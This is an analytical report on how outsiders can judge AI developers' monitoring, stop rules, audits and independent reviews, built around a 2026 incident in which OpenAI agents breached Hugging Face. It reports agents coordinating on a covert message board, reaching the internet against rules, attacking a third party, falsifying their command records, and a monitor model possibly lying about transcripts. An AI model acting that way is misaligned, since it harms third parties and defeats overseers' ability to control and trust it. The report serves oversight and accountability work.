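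There are reasonable objections to publishing all this, since detailed results could end up in the training data of later models or help an attacker. But a single rate reveals far less than a description of the cases the monitor missed. A company could publish the rate and the number of test cases, and show the cases only to reviewers with confidential access.

Competition is a harder problem, because a company that reports a catch rate of 48% looks worse than a rival that reports its monitor flags 80% of attacks, even though their systems may be identical. GovAI's recommendations would work best if every developer followed them at once, or if customers and regulators learned to ask what an 80% rate leaves out.

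### Planting violations to see what happens

Synthetic attacks are a form of seeded test, in which someone plants known violations in the system to see whether the monitoring finds them. Because the tester knows how many violations were planted, they can count the ones the monitor missed, even if such violations are rare in practice. People can also look for missed violations by reading a random sample of the transcripts the monitor did not flag, but this works only for common problems. If one transcript in 20,000 contains a violation, a person who reads 1,000 of them has only about a 5% chance of finding any.

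A company that tests its monitor with planted violations has to plant enough of them to support a claim about its catch rate. If it plants 29 violations of one kind and catches them all, it can say with 95% confidence that its catch rate for that kind is above 90%. If it plants five and catches them all, it can only say with the same confidence that the rate is above about 55%.

Realism is the hardest part, because nobody has a collection of real catastrophic attacks by agents to copy. Anthropic's results suggest that artificial cases can be too easy. When the company upgraded one of its monitors, the share of artificial dangerous transcripts it flagged rose from 92% to 100%. On seven real internal transcripts that staff had picked out for reckless behavior or security risks, the number flagged fell from six to five. That difference could easily be chance, but the artificial cases alone would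 have made the new monitor look perfect.

A larger study found the same problem in a monitor that OpenAI had retired. *Attack Policy Selection can Mislead Monitor Evaluators* (2026) describes a monitor built on GPT-5.4, the model behind OpenAI's March results, with a prompt supplied by OpenAI. It watched another company's model work on computer infrastructure. Faisal (2026) reports in *UK Institute Finds AI Safety Monitors Missed Up to 23% of Attacks* that the same monitor missed between 0.2% and 0.5% of harmful actions in ordinary tests, but 23% when the researchers prepared the test cases more carefully. A company could truthfully have published only the first result, and outsiders would then have expected about 2 to 5 misses in 1,000 attacks instead of 230.

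Real incidents make more realistic test cases. Anthropic replayed its own incidents to see whether newer safeguards would have caught them. Its new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behavior reliably. A new offline monitor that reads the chain of thought missed the incident that worried the company most, because it treated the agent's mistaken account of its situation as correct. It caught all the others, so counting every incident equally would have given it a fairly good score. Replays are also limited because the next serious incident may not resemble past ones.

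Another approach is to train a model to produce violations itself. Anthropic trained one to put flaws into code and evade the company's pre-release audits. The auditors missed it, but the monitoring detected its harmful behavior. This is useful evidence for monitoring as a separate layer of protection, although it comes from a single model whose misbehavior Anthropic designed.

A seeded test should also be blind, meaning that the people who review the flags don't know which ones are planted. A reviewer who expects a test this week will probably read more carefully than usual, so the test will overstate what they normally catch. Blindness matters less for a software filter, provided nobody has adjusted it for the test. If planted transcripts mention an old version of a model or a project that doesn't exist, reviewers will soon learn to spot them. Telling reviewers that tests happen all year,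 without saying when, does no harm and may help, because it gives them a reason to take every flag seriously.

Someone other than the monitor's builder should design the test. Builders tend to test for the attacks they thought of while building, which are the ones the monitor is most likely to catch. They also have a reason to choose easy cases if their bonus or reputation depends on the score. An outsider brings different ideas. The tester from METR, for example, found several vulnerabilities in Anthropic's monitoring that were new to the company, although Anthropic considered none as severe as those it already knew about. Charnock and colleagues propose that outside assessors working inside a company should test whether its monitors reliably flag harmful behavior, including behavior that agents try to hide.

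An outside tester's results also go out of date. The METR tester worked mostly against an older version of Anthropic's monitor. That version largely stopped five of the ten moderate-effort strategies, and the newer one largely stopped 7.5. The gain seems real, because the tester found the attacks that made the difference without tuning them against either version. But a tester who spent three weeks on the newer monitor might have found attacks that worked better against it, so 7.5 out of 10 may be too high.

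### Undercover tests at airports

Airport security has used seeded tests for years, and some results have become public. In June 2015 ABC News reported that undercover investigators from the U.S. Department of Homeland Security had carried mock explosives or banned weapons past airport screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The screeners caught about 4%, and even allowing for luck, their true catch rate for such attempts was probably below 12%.

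These tests were realistic and blind, and the investigators worked for the department's inspector general rather than the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which runs the checkpoints. The TSA already had an easier test. Its X-ray machines sometimes add the image of a weapon to the X-ray of a real bag, then display a notice that it was a test. This measures whether screeners recognize a weapon on a screen, which is one of several steps. Even if they do well, the checkpoint can still let weapons through because of a poor search or a faulty scanner. Similarly, a developer that tests its monitor on prepared transcripts learns how well the monitor flags problems, but not how well the rest of the pipeline works.

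The airport results also show that an absence of disasters proves little. By 2015, no one had successfully bombed or hijacked an airliner leaving an American airport since the attacks of September 2001. If the screeners really caught so few weapons, this must have been mainly because few people tried, perhaps because the checkpoints deterred them. An AI developer has less reason to count on deterrence, since its agents have no punishment to fear.

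Reporters got these figures from officials, because the TSA did not publish them. The full results stayed secret so that they would not help terrorists. The failure rate alone was enough for Congress and the public to demand changes, and an attacker could learn little from it about how to get a weapon through. In 2017 ABC News reported that screeners had failed more than half of a new round of tests. The new round may have been easier, so the lower failure rate may not mean that screening had improved.

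AI developers could test themselves much more often than airports can, because an undercover investigator has to travel to a checkpoint, while a developer can plant a recorded transcript in its traffic every day at almost no cost. A planted transcript tests every step from reading the transcript to recognizing the violation, but not whether the system would have recorded the violation properly. To test that, the company would have to make a live agent misbehave somewhere it can do no damage. Some of the agents in the Hugging Face incident falsified the record of their own commands, so recording deserves testing too.

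A catch rate measured on last year's agents may be too high for this year's. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026), written for AISI, reports that many of the properties that make frontier models possible to oversee are weakening, some of them faster than expected. A company that publishes a catch rate should therefore give the date of the test and name the models it covered.

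## Whether alerts and staff warnings lead to action

A monitor that catches a violation prevents harm only if someone then stops the agent or undoes the damage. Before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, people at OpenAI had noticed signs of trouble three times, the first more than six weeks before the breach. Each time, the agents kept working or soon started again.

### Three warnings before the breach

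All three warnings involved the internal software store. Agents were meant to work alone, but they had been using the store as a message board since May. Agents taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit security flaws, later used it too. The dates below come mostly from OpenAI's technical report.

| Date in 2026 | What people or software noticed | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
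| Late May | A team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | It has described no response |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, which responders traced to ExploitGym | Let the run continue |
| July 5 | An alert followed an outage of the software store | Repaired the store and resumed cybersecurity tests on July 7 |
| July 11–13 | Nobody at OpenAI noticed its agents breaching Hugging Face | Nothing |
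| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that it had suffered a security incident | Contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer worried about its own data |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym runs that day |
| July 20 | Staff found evidence linking the agents to the breach | Told Hugging Face, then the public on July 21 |

The June 27 alert was about agents scanning OpenAI's internal network. Responders worked out that agents were using the store as a message board and as a route to other parts of the network. On-call staff then advised that there was no need to stop the run.

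On July 5 responders discovered that someone had taken administrator-level control of the store. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the route the agents had used and reported the flaw to the store's maker. The rebuilt store no longer contained the message board, but OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes this as a side effect of the repairs. OpenAI believed it had fixed the problem, according to Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026). By July 8 agents were back on the internet and had built a new message board by a different method.

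The leaders responsible for the July 5 response did not know about the message board or understand why the agents' communication mattered, although one team had seen the board in May and so had the June responders. Anyone who knew about all three events would have seen that the agents cooperated, had already reached the internet and had now taken over a shared service. The leaders saw an outage and a software flaw, so they fixed the flaw but did not address the agents' habit of looking for a way out. Some of the agents that rebuilt the message board came from a model that had been in training while the first board existed.

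Better detection alone would not have solved this. The catch rate ends when a reviewer recognizes a violation, but preventing harm also depends on how often the company then acts effectively and in time. If a company catches 48% of serious violations and acts in time on half of those, it stops 24%. (The second rate is invented.)

It is fair to make some allowance for hindsight, because an alert that now looks decisive may have seemed routine at the time, and OpenAI hasn't said how many other alerts its responders handled that month. The company's own assessments differ slightly. Its technical report says some early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, while its blog post published the same day says they "should have".

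### A pause unless the alert is false

OpenAI has since connected its chain-of-thought monitors to a system that aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity appears. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour, who may end the experiment. The company expects the teams to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes of the page that the alert is false.

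On June 27, responders confirmed that the alert was real, then decided that the activity was tolerable. The most important part of the new rule is that a real alert of the highest severity should lead to a pause by default, even if the people on call think the risk is small. Toyota's factories have long used a similar rule. When a worker notices a defect and pulls a cord, the assembly line stops at a fixed point unless a team leader resolves the problem first.

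On July 19, the security alert came at 12:03 UTC. At 14:43, agents were using stolen credentials to read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that these included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's own monitoring tool. Responders didn't begin stopping the ExploitGym runs until 17:37. If the alert had paged someone immediately and the new rule had applied, the pause would have been due within half an hour, by 12:33. Even if the page had taken half an hour to arrive, the deadline would have been 13:03, well before the agents read the secrets.

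The rule applies only to the most severe alerts, so a company could avoid most pauses by rating alerts as moderate. OpenAI "expects" a pause, which leaves some room for exceptions, and the 30-minute notification is only a goal. False alarms also disrupt work. If a monitor sends ten severe alerts a day, all false, and responders can clear eight within half an hour, the rule forces two needless pauses every day. Researchers waiting for their results will soon press for a higher threshold for severe alerts or faster clearances. A strict stop rule therefore needs a fairly accurate monitor, or staff will find ways around it.

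Pausing all the affected work is also hard. OpenAI reported on July 23 that it had shut down all work involving the family of models behind the incident, then found another version still running and shut it down on July 29. The company is building tools to halt every test of a given type across its systems, and others to end a test automatically if nobody answers a page. Both would help more than another written policy because they make pausing less dependent on which staff are available.

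### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI says its current chain-of-thought monitoring would have caught the first relevant activity and paged its security team "more than a day" before the breach, but the monitoring did not cover these tests at the time.

The claim is plausible. The agents often stated explicitly what they were doing. One reasoned that it was attacking Hugging Face with a leaked token and that this was "arguably unauthorized". A monitor that read this could easily have flagged it. Agents had also been back on the internet for about three days before confidential data was first taken from Hugging Face's servers, early on July 11, which left plenty of time to page someone.

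However, OpenAI tested its monitors on an incident it already understood. It says that when it reviewed past transcripts, it used hindsight to make its monitor better at finding the kinds of behavior involved. It has not said whether the version in the claim includes those improvements. If it does, the result gives outsiders little evidence of how well the monitor would detect an unfamiliar kind of attack.

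Outsiders also can't tell how selective the monitor is. A monitor that sends 50 severe pages a day would have sent at least one over a day before the breach, whatever the agents were doing. To make the claim checkable, OpenAI could publish the time and severity of the first page and how many other pages the same monitor would have sent that week. It could also let an outside reviewer run a frozen version of the monitor on the July transcripts and on ordinary ones.

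Even if the claim is entirely true, the new monitor would have given staff only an extra day's notice. OpenAI already had three warnings: a sighting in late May, about 46 days before the breach, an alert in June, 14 days before, and an outage in July, six days before. Whether a fourth would have prevented the breach depends mainly on the new rule about pausing, which has had no comparable public test.

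The outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research also could not settle whether OpenAI acts on warnings. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI asked it to cover only July 7 to July 13. That excluded the decisions made in May, in June and on July 5, which are the best evidence of how the company responds to a warning.

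### Who needs the authority to stop work

The person who receives an alert should be able to pause the work without first asking the project leader, who has deadlines and will often know a good innocent explanation for what an agent did. Pausing also shouldn't require a committee's approval, because someone on call can't assemble a committee in the middle of the night.

Pausing a run can be worthwhile even when an alert is probably harmless. Suppose a pause costs *C*, a serious break-in costs *H*, and pausing has a probability *p* of preventing one. Pausing is worthwhile on average if *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, or *p* > *C*/*H*. To use invented figures, if a pause costs $100,000 in idle computers and lost time, and a break-in costs $50 million, pausing is worthwhile if it has more than a one-in-500 chance of preventing the break-in. At these costs, a responder who is 99% sure that an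 alert is harmless should still pause the run if pausing would prevent a break-in.

Few people would pause an agent's run without a rule to protect them. Colleagues notice immediately when a pause delays a project, but they don't see the break-in it prevented. A responder who stops three harmless runs in a month may get a reputation for overreacting. A company can reduce this pressure by deciding in advance when to pause a run, and by treating pauses that turn out to be unnecessary as a normal part of monitoring.

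Authority to restart a run matters as much as authority to stop one. OpenAI's tests stopped in early July, and the decision to resume them on July 7 had serious consequences. The people who approved it needed to know why the agents had attacked the store and whether they would try again. OpenAI promises clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve a restart, but it has not named the people or teams. A sensible arrangement would let any responder stop a run, but require someone outside the project who has seen all related alerts to approve a restart.

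OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding it for success. This requirement would put the burden of proof on those who want to continue training, as the 30-minute rule does for alerts.

The company has also shown that it can pause training. After the breach, it halted reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* adds that its largest planned run remained on hold. Such a pause is expensive, which makes it more credible than a promise. But it came after a public scandal, when almost any company would have felt pressure to act.

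A company's response to a warning is more informative about its ordinary practice when the problem isn't yet public. In *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, OpenAI describes limited internal use of a model built for long tasks. Staff saw failures that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It restored limited access after adding new tests and monitoring. This shows that an internal warning can lead to a pause before outsiders know of any problem. But outsiders learned of this case because OpenAI chose to describe it, so they can't tell how many similar warnings led to no action.

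### When warnings never reach the board

Warnings can also stop at senior management before reaching the board. American courts have considered such cases in shareholder lawsuits against directors. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, directors must make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings the company's central risks to the board's attention. They can also be liable if they knowingly ignore risks reported through it.

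*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) concerned the ice cream maker Blue Bell. In 2015, listeria in its products made people ill, and three died. Managers had received reports of contamination in earlier years, but the board's minutes contained no sign that anyone had told the directors. The board had no committee for food safety and no regular schedule for discussing it. Blue Bell pointed out that it had food safety manuals and that regulators inspected its plants. Delaware's Supreme Court let the lawsuit proceed because activity below board level didn't show that the board had tried to oversee the risk.

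The 2021 Boeing case followed two crashes of the company's 737 MAX that killed 346 people. Shareholders alleged that no board committee was responsible for aircraft safety and that the board did not discuss it regularly. Delaware's Court of Chancery allowed claims against the directors to proceed, including a claim that they had disregarded the first crash as a warning. Insurers later paid $237.5 million to settle. In 2018, a senior manager at the factory that built the plane had urged his superiors to halt production because he feared that exhausted workers were making mistakes. Acting on his warning might not have prevented the crashes, which had other main causes. But the case shows how a serious concern can circulate among managers without prompting a decision by the board.

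Both rulings came before any trial, so the judges assumed that the shareholders' allegations were true. The legal standard is also easy to meet, since a board that sets up a safety committee and reads its reports will usually satisfy it, even if the reports are poor. The cases are more useful as examples of how warnings fail to reach a board. Blue Bell and Boeing both had safety staff and procedures, but neither board had a dependable way to learn what the staff knew.

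OpenAI has a board-level safety committee and an internal group of safety leaders that advises management. The technical report describes both as part of the oversight of the company's investigation and repairs, but it does not say whether either heard about the May sighting or the June alert before the breach. An outsider who wants to judge the board's oversight should ask for the date on which the board first learned of each.

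### What internal auditors could check

An internal audit team examines whether a company's controls work, and reports to the board instead of to the managers who run those controls. Banks and listed companies commonly have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) considered how AI developers could set up such a team, and found little evidence that outside checks of these companies covered how the whole organization manages risk, rather than only particular models and security certificates.

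Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of the models, of the systems around them, and of how the company makes decisions. An audit of systems would test whether monitoring produces alerts that staff can act on, and whether responders can contain a problem under real conditions. An audit of decisions would examine who has the power to intervene and how warnings reach them. The OpenAI incident involved failures in both systems and decisions. Auditing only the decisions would be cheaper, but could miss a control that fails in practice. They cite the credit bureau Equifax, which had documented procedures for handling security incidents but left a known flaw unpatched before its 2017 data breach.

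An auditor at an AI developer could choose 30 closed alerts at random and find out who learned of each one, who decided what to do, and whether that person knew about related alerts. The June 27 alert would have raised obvious questions. Auditors could also run unannounced drills in which the person on call has to halt a harmless test, and measure how long it takes for every copy to stop. On July 29, OpenAI discovered a model version it had overlooked, which suggests that such a drill would reveal problems.

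Audits are too slow to catch an incident in progress. Gomez and colleagues estimate that even a rapid review takes six to eight weeks. A review that began with the May 26 escape would have finished between July 7 and July 21, at best a few days before the breach. The benefit would have to come from an earlier audit that found the weak links between teams. Ordinary audits are annual, which may be too infrequent for a company whose models and staff change so quickly. Gomez and colleagues suggest more frequent follow-up after serious incidents.

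The other difficulty is independence. Auditors with enough technical knowledge may come from the safety team whose work they are checking, and outsiders may dismiss their findings as the company assessing itself. Gomez and colleagues favor an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists when needed. That person can still be ignored, but can report directly to the board, which the OpenAI team that saw agents on the internet in May apparently could not do.

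### Hotlines for employees

Employees often notice problems that no monitor is looking for. Most large companies have a hotline for reporting misconduct. For *Paper Versus Practice* (2020), Soltes tested the hotlines of nearly 250 companies and ran into obstacles at about a fifth of them, such as contact details that didn't work. A monthly test call would reveal a dead phone line, so these companies had presumably not been checking.

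A working hotline can still be useless if nobody trusts it. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch used records from NAVEX Global, a firm that runs hotlines for other companies. They found that companies whose employees filed more reports went on to face fewer lawsuits and pay less in fines and settlements. In a 2018 *Harvard Business Review* article based on an earlier version of the work, they reported that an increase of one standard deviation in hotline use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less in settlements over three years.

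Heavy use of a hotline therefore looks like a good sign on average, perhaps because managers hear about problems while they are still small. The study can't prove that the reports caused the improvement, because a well-run company may both encourage its staff to speak up and have fewer violations. All the companies had hired the same hotline provider, so the results don't show whether having a hotline is better than having none. But they are a good reason to distrust a company that presents a lack of reports as a good sign.

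Hotlines may not suit the kind of warning that mattered at OpenAI. An engineer who notices that an agent has reached the internet would probably think of it as a bug, not as a colleague breaking the law. OpenAI has not said whether the team that noticed this in May reported it, or to whom. A developer needs a simple, routine way for staff to report strange behavior by agents, and someone whose job is to connect related reports. The developer could test this process as it tests a monitor, by planting a report and timing how long it takes to reach someone who can stop the run.

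Agents might use such a channel too. OpenAI found that some agents read the message board, judged the hacking to be wrong and refused to join in, but it describes no case of an agent alerting a human. If agents could report other agents, a developer would have another source of warnings, though it would have to watch for false reports.

### What AI companies promise their staff

OpenAI published its Raising Concerns Policy in October 2024. The policy forbids retaliation and gives staff several ways to report a concern, including an anonymous hotline. In May of that year, reporters had revealed that departing employees risked losing their equity if they refused to sign agreements not to criticize the company. OpenAI released former staff from those terms after the reports.

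Anthropic's safety framework from the same month promised staff a way to report anonymously if the company failed to follow it. Reports would go to the executive in charge of the framework, or to board members if they concerned that executive's own conduct.

In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, found that OpenAI was the only one of seven companies it graded that had published its full whistleblowing policy. Publishing the policy lets employees and outsiders hold a company to its terms. But a policy takes little effort to write, so by itself it is weak evidence that managers listen to warnings.

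Evidence of what happens to people who raise concerns comes mostly from disputes. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, said in 2024 that he had sent board members a memo criticizing the company's security and that OpenAI later gave the memo as a reason for firing him. The company denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. Outsiders can't resolve a case like this from the two accounts, and would learn more from yearly figures showing how many safety concerns employees raised, how many led to a change, and how many of those employees had left a year later. If the numbers were small enough to identify individuals, the company could give them to an auditor or combine several years.

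If a company ignores an important alert, the reviewers who know about it are among the few people who could contradict its public account, and a gag clause can silence them. Letting reviewers speak makes a company's claims about its monitoring more credible, because a company with poor monitoring would prefer not to risk being contradicted.

### Figures that would show whether warnings matter

Outsiders could ask a developer to publish its stop rules before an incident. A rule such as "pause within 30 minutes unless the alert is false" lets outsiders judge later whether staff followed it. If the developer writes the rule afterward, almost any response can look reasonable. The rule should define the most severe category of alert and name the role, though not necessarily the person, with authority to pause and restart.

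The next thing to request is a count of pauses and overrides. An override is a decision to let work continue even though an alert has met the conditions for stopping it. The June 27 decision would have been an override if the current rule had existed then and the alert had met its severity threshold. A company may be reluctant to record overrides because a log of ignored warnings would be damaging in a lawsuit. That risk also makes the log valuable, because people are more careful about decisions they have to sign.

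The time from alert to action is useful too, but an average can mislead. Suppose staff act on 90 of 100 severe alerts after 20 minutes each and never act on the other ten. The company can truthfully report an average response time of 20 minutes, because the ignored alerts have no response time. The June 27 alert would be missing from the average for the same reason. A better measure is the share of all severe alerts that led to a pause or were proven false within the time limit, which here is at most 90%.

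| Figure | How a company could make it look better | A useful check |
|---|---|---|
| Number of severe alerts | Rate serious alerts as moderate | An auditor rates a random sample again |
| Share cleared as false within the limit | Clear alerts without proper investigation | The auditor reopens some of the cleared alerts |
| Number of overrides | Record them as false alarms, or not at all | Compare the log with runs that continued after an alert |
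| Time from alert to pause | Leave out alerts that nobody acted on | Report the share of all severe alerts resolved in time |
| Restarts after a pause | Count a repair as a success once work resumes | Report how often the same behavior returned within 30 days |

The last row matters because OpenAI's response in early July would have scored well on speed. Responders took the compromised store offline on the day of the alert and had a rebuilt one running by the next morning, but the message board was back two days later.

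OpenAI could publish such figures through the framework it introduced in September 2026 for tracking and disclosing misaligned behavior. It released the framework with six reports of incidents from the previous six months, including one in which an agent uploaded files to the internet without asking the user. An analyst quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI flags new concerning AI behavior, to track model misalignment regularly* (2026) called the framework a step in the right direction but noted that it "remains internal and voluntary". Descriptions of what agents did help researchers understand the models, but to judge the company, outsiders also need to know when someone first noticed each problem, who was told and how long the agent kept running.

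## What makes an outside review independent

A company that publishes figures on its alerts and pauses still decides what to count, so outsiders have good reason to want someone else to check. But an outside reviewer may depend on the company for a fee or for permission to come back. The best evidence on how much this dependence matters, and on what helps, comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat.

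### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat factories with a high potential to pollute have had to send the state regulator an annual environmental audit. The factory hires and pays the auditor, who visits three times a year and measures pollution in the wastewater and chimney gases. The rules look strict on paper. Audit teams need technical degrees and a new certificate every two years, no firm may audit the same factory more than three years in a row, and auditors who file false reports can lose their certificates.

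In practice, a factory could buy a favorable report. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues found in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013) that factories paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Many auditors apparently skipped measurements and invented the numbers. Auditors reported that 93% of plants met the legal limit for airborne particles, but independent technicians found that only 41% did. Auditors placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, where a reading shows compliance without looking suspicious, while the technicians found 19% there.

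Those figures come from plants that kept the old system. For the other half of the 473 plants in the study, picked by lottery, the researchers and the regulator changed the rules:

1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a modest profit.
3. Technicians from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. The researchers called these visits back-checks.
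4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Even if technicians repeat only one reading in five, chosen at random, there is about an 89% chance that they will repeat at least one of ten readings an auditor invented.

Under the old rules, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limits. The new rules cut such reports by about 80%. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the dirtiest plants improved the most. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules at the same time reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the gain came mainly from changing the auditors' incentives rather than from finding more honest auditors.

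The researchers introduced the four changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. They argue that the parts depend on each other. A factory can still bribe a well-paid auditor if nobody repeats the readings, and a back-check does little to deter an auditor whose next job depends on being lenient. Some false reporting continued under the package. For airborne particles, auditors still put 39% of plants in the band just below the limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

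Honest audits also needed a regulator willing to act on them. In the year before the study, Gujarat's regulator had cut off utilities such as water or electricity at about one in ten of the plants. A truthful report on an AI developer's monitoring will change less if none of its readers can penalize the developer.

### Auditors who had been there before

Large brands often send auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers' factories. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed nearly 17,000 of these audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer when the team had visited that supplier before, when its members had less experience or training, and when all of them were men.

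Nobody assigned these auditors at random, so some of the differences may come from the factories rather than the auditors. A supplier that pays for its own audit may have better conditions to begin with. But the result on payment fits the Gujarat experiment, which used random assignment.

The result on training is a warning that independence isn't enough. A reviewer with no ties to an AI developer but little understanding of how its agents work could look at a broken monitoring system and find nothing wrong. But the people who understand these systems best have often worked for the developers or reviewed them several times, and repeat visits were also associated with fewer reported violations.

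### How METR compares with the Gujarat auditors

METR has done much of the published outside work on how developers handle risks from their own agents. Its arrangements meet one of the Gujarat conditions fairly well but barely meet the others.

| Condition in Gujarat | METR's reviews of AI developers |
|---|---|
| Someone else picks the reviewer | The developer agrees to let METR in, and can decline |
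| A central pool pays | Donors fund METR, though developers give it free computing credits |
| A second team repeats some of the work without warning | METR describes no such check |
| Accurate reviewers earn more | No |

METR's funding is a strength because no developer can threaten to withhold a fee. METR relies on donations, has a policy on conflicts of interest, and raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. But it still needs access, which only developers can grant. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even an auditor whose pay doesn't depend on the results may feel that continued access depends on favorable ones. Gujarat's auditors would have been in a similar position if the central pool had paid them but each factory could have refused them entry.

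Letting companies pick their reviewers also makes a favorable review less informative. In the invented example from the beginning, 90% of companies with good monitoring passed a test and 30% of those with poor monitoring did, so a pass raised an outsider's estimate of the chance that a company's monitoring was good from 50% to 75%. Suppose each company can quietly try three reviewers and publish the best result. If the reviewers' verdicts are independent, nearly all companies with good monitoring will get at least one pass, and so will 66% of those with poor monitoring. A pass then raises the estimate to only 60%.

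### Six days at OpenAI

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI let in two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that the team spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine researchers in some depth. The team took no fee but used roughly $400,000 in free computing credits.

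OpenAI set the dates the investigation would cover, which METR gives as June 26 to July 13. That window is wider than the one in press accounts, but virtually all the transcripts METR reviewed were from July 7 or later. OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions, mostly about which models took part, what the agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned remedies were out of scope. The June 27 alert fell within the dates, but none of the questions covered whether staff were right to let the agents continue, which matters most for judging whether OpenAI's monitoring works.

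OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the collection was incomplete, OpenAI invited the team back and provided 1,196 transcripts from a simpler search for agents that had used the main message board. The two sets overlapped and came to about 1,300 transcripts in total, all with the agents' raw chains of thought. This counts in OpenAI's favor, because a company that mainly wanted a favorable verdict could have stopped after the first visit. But the team could not search OpenAI's systems itself, so it had to know what to ask for.

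Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, too long for three people to read, so the team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyze them. Sol is an OpenAI model that had taken part in the incident. METR found that it often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that it had lied in its analysis. Having another developer's model analyze a sample of the transcripts would have been a useful check, though OpenAI would have had to let a competitor's model read them.

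OpenAI could also redact any non-public information. METR's private report to the company included more than 100 excerpts from agents' chains of thought. OpenAI allowed 30 in the public version, so METR paraphrased others. METR did have the right to describe the general terms of the work, and it states at the top of the public version that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions.

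METR writes in a footnote that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that it knew its report might discourage other developers from inviting outsiders in after an incident. It says these considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction, though it stands by its conclusions. Few reviewers admit this much, but readers can't tell which passages would have been different. METR faced pressure similar to that on Gujarat's auditors, who also needed to be invited back the next year, although nothing suggests that METR reported anything false.

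METR argues in its defense that early, voluntary access is very valuable and that this case sets a good precedent. OpenAI was still working out what had happened when the team arrived, and without the invitation no outsider would have read the transcripts. The results were also unflattering, since METR reported that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack. If a harsher report had persuaded the next developer to invite nobody, the public could have known less.

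That argument is strong as long as developers can refuse a review, but it would be much weaker if the law required them to admit a reviewer. Even in a voluntary review, METR could make its compromises easier to judge by publishing a list of the changes the company requested, without the confidential details, or by depositing the original draft with a body that doesn't depend on the company's goodwill.

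### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has invited METR to review its risk reports since 2025. The first report covered the risk that Anthropic's models might sabotage the company's work. METR received the unredacted report and an internal team's draft critique, and interviewed key employees. Anthropic also asked METR to comment on whether the redactions were appropriate.

The clearest sign that METR will criticize a company it depends on came in May 2026. In a section of its February risk report, Anthropic had argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its models automating research and development. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concluded that the section did not adequately support this. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used the model. METR objected to the survey's sample size and question wording,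 and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because other evidence, including its own tests, suggested that the model could not automate this research. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the report's evidence. A reviewer eager to please could have announced the agreement and left out that reservation. Similarly, a reviewer may accept that a developer's agents are low-risk without believing that the developer's monitoring would catch a dangerous one.

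METR published two versions of this review, one covering the report it first received and another that anticipated Anthropic's corrections. It recommends the first to readers. Otherwise, a company could use the reviewer as a free editor, fix the flaws before most people noticed them, and appear to have passed easily.

METR didn't lose its access over the criticism. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive access like that of employees. 春夏冬 reports in a Japanese news article, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (2026), that the team has six people, company hardware and a place to work, and that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. This is only one case, but it is some evidence against the fear that an honest reviewer will not be invited back.

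Five days later, METR published a review with weaker terms, which it had agreed to before the new arrangement. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, describe their work as relatively lightweight and based only on the company's internal version of the August report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication. It made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Even an unused veto makes a published review less informative, as did each company's right to withdraw quietly from METR's review of four developers.

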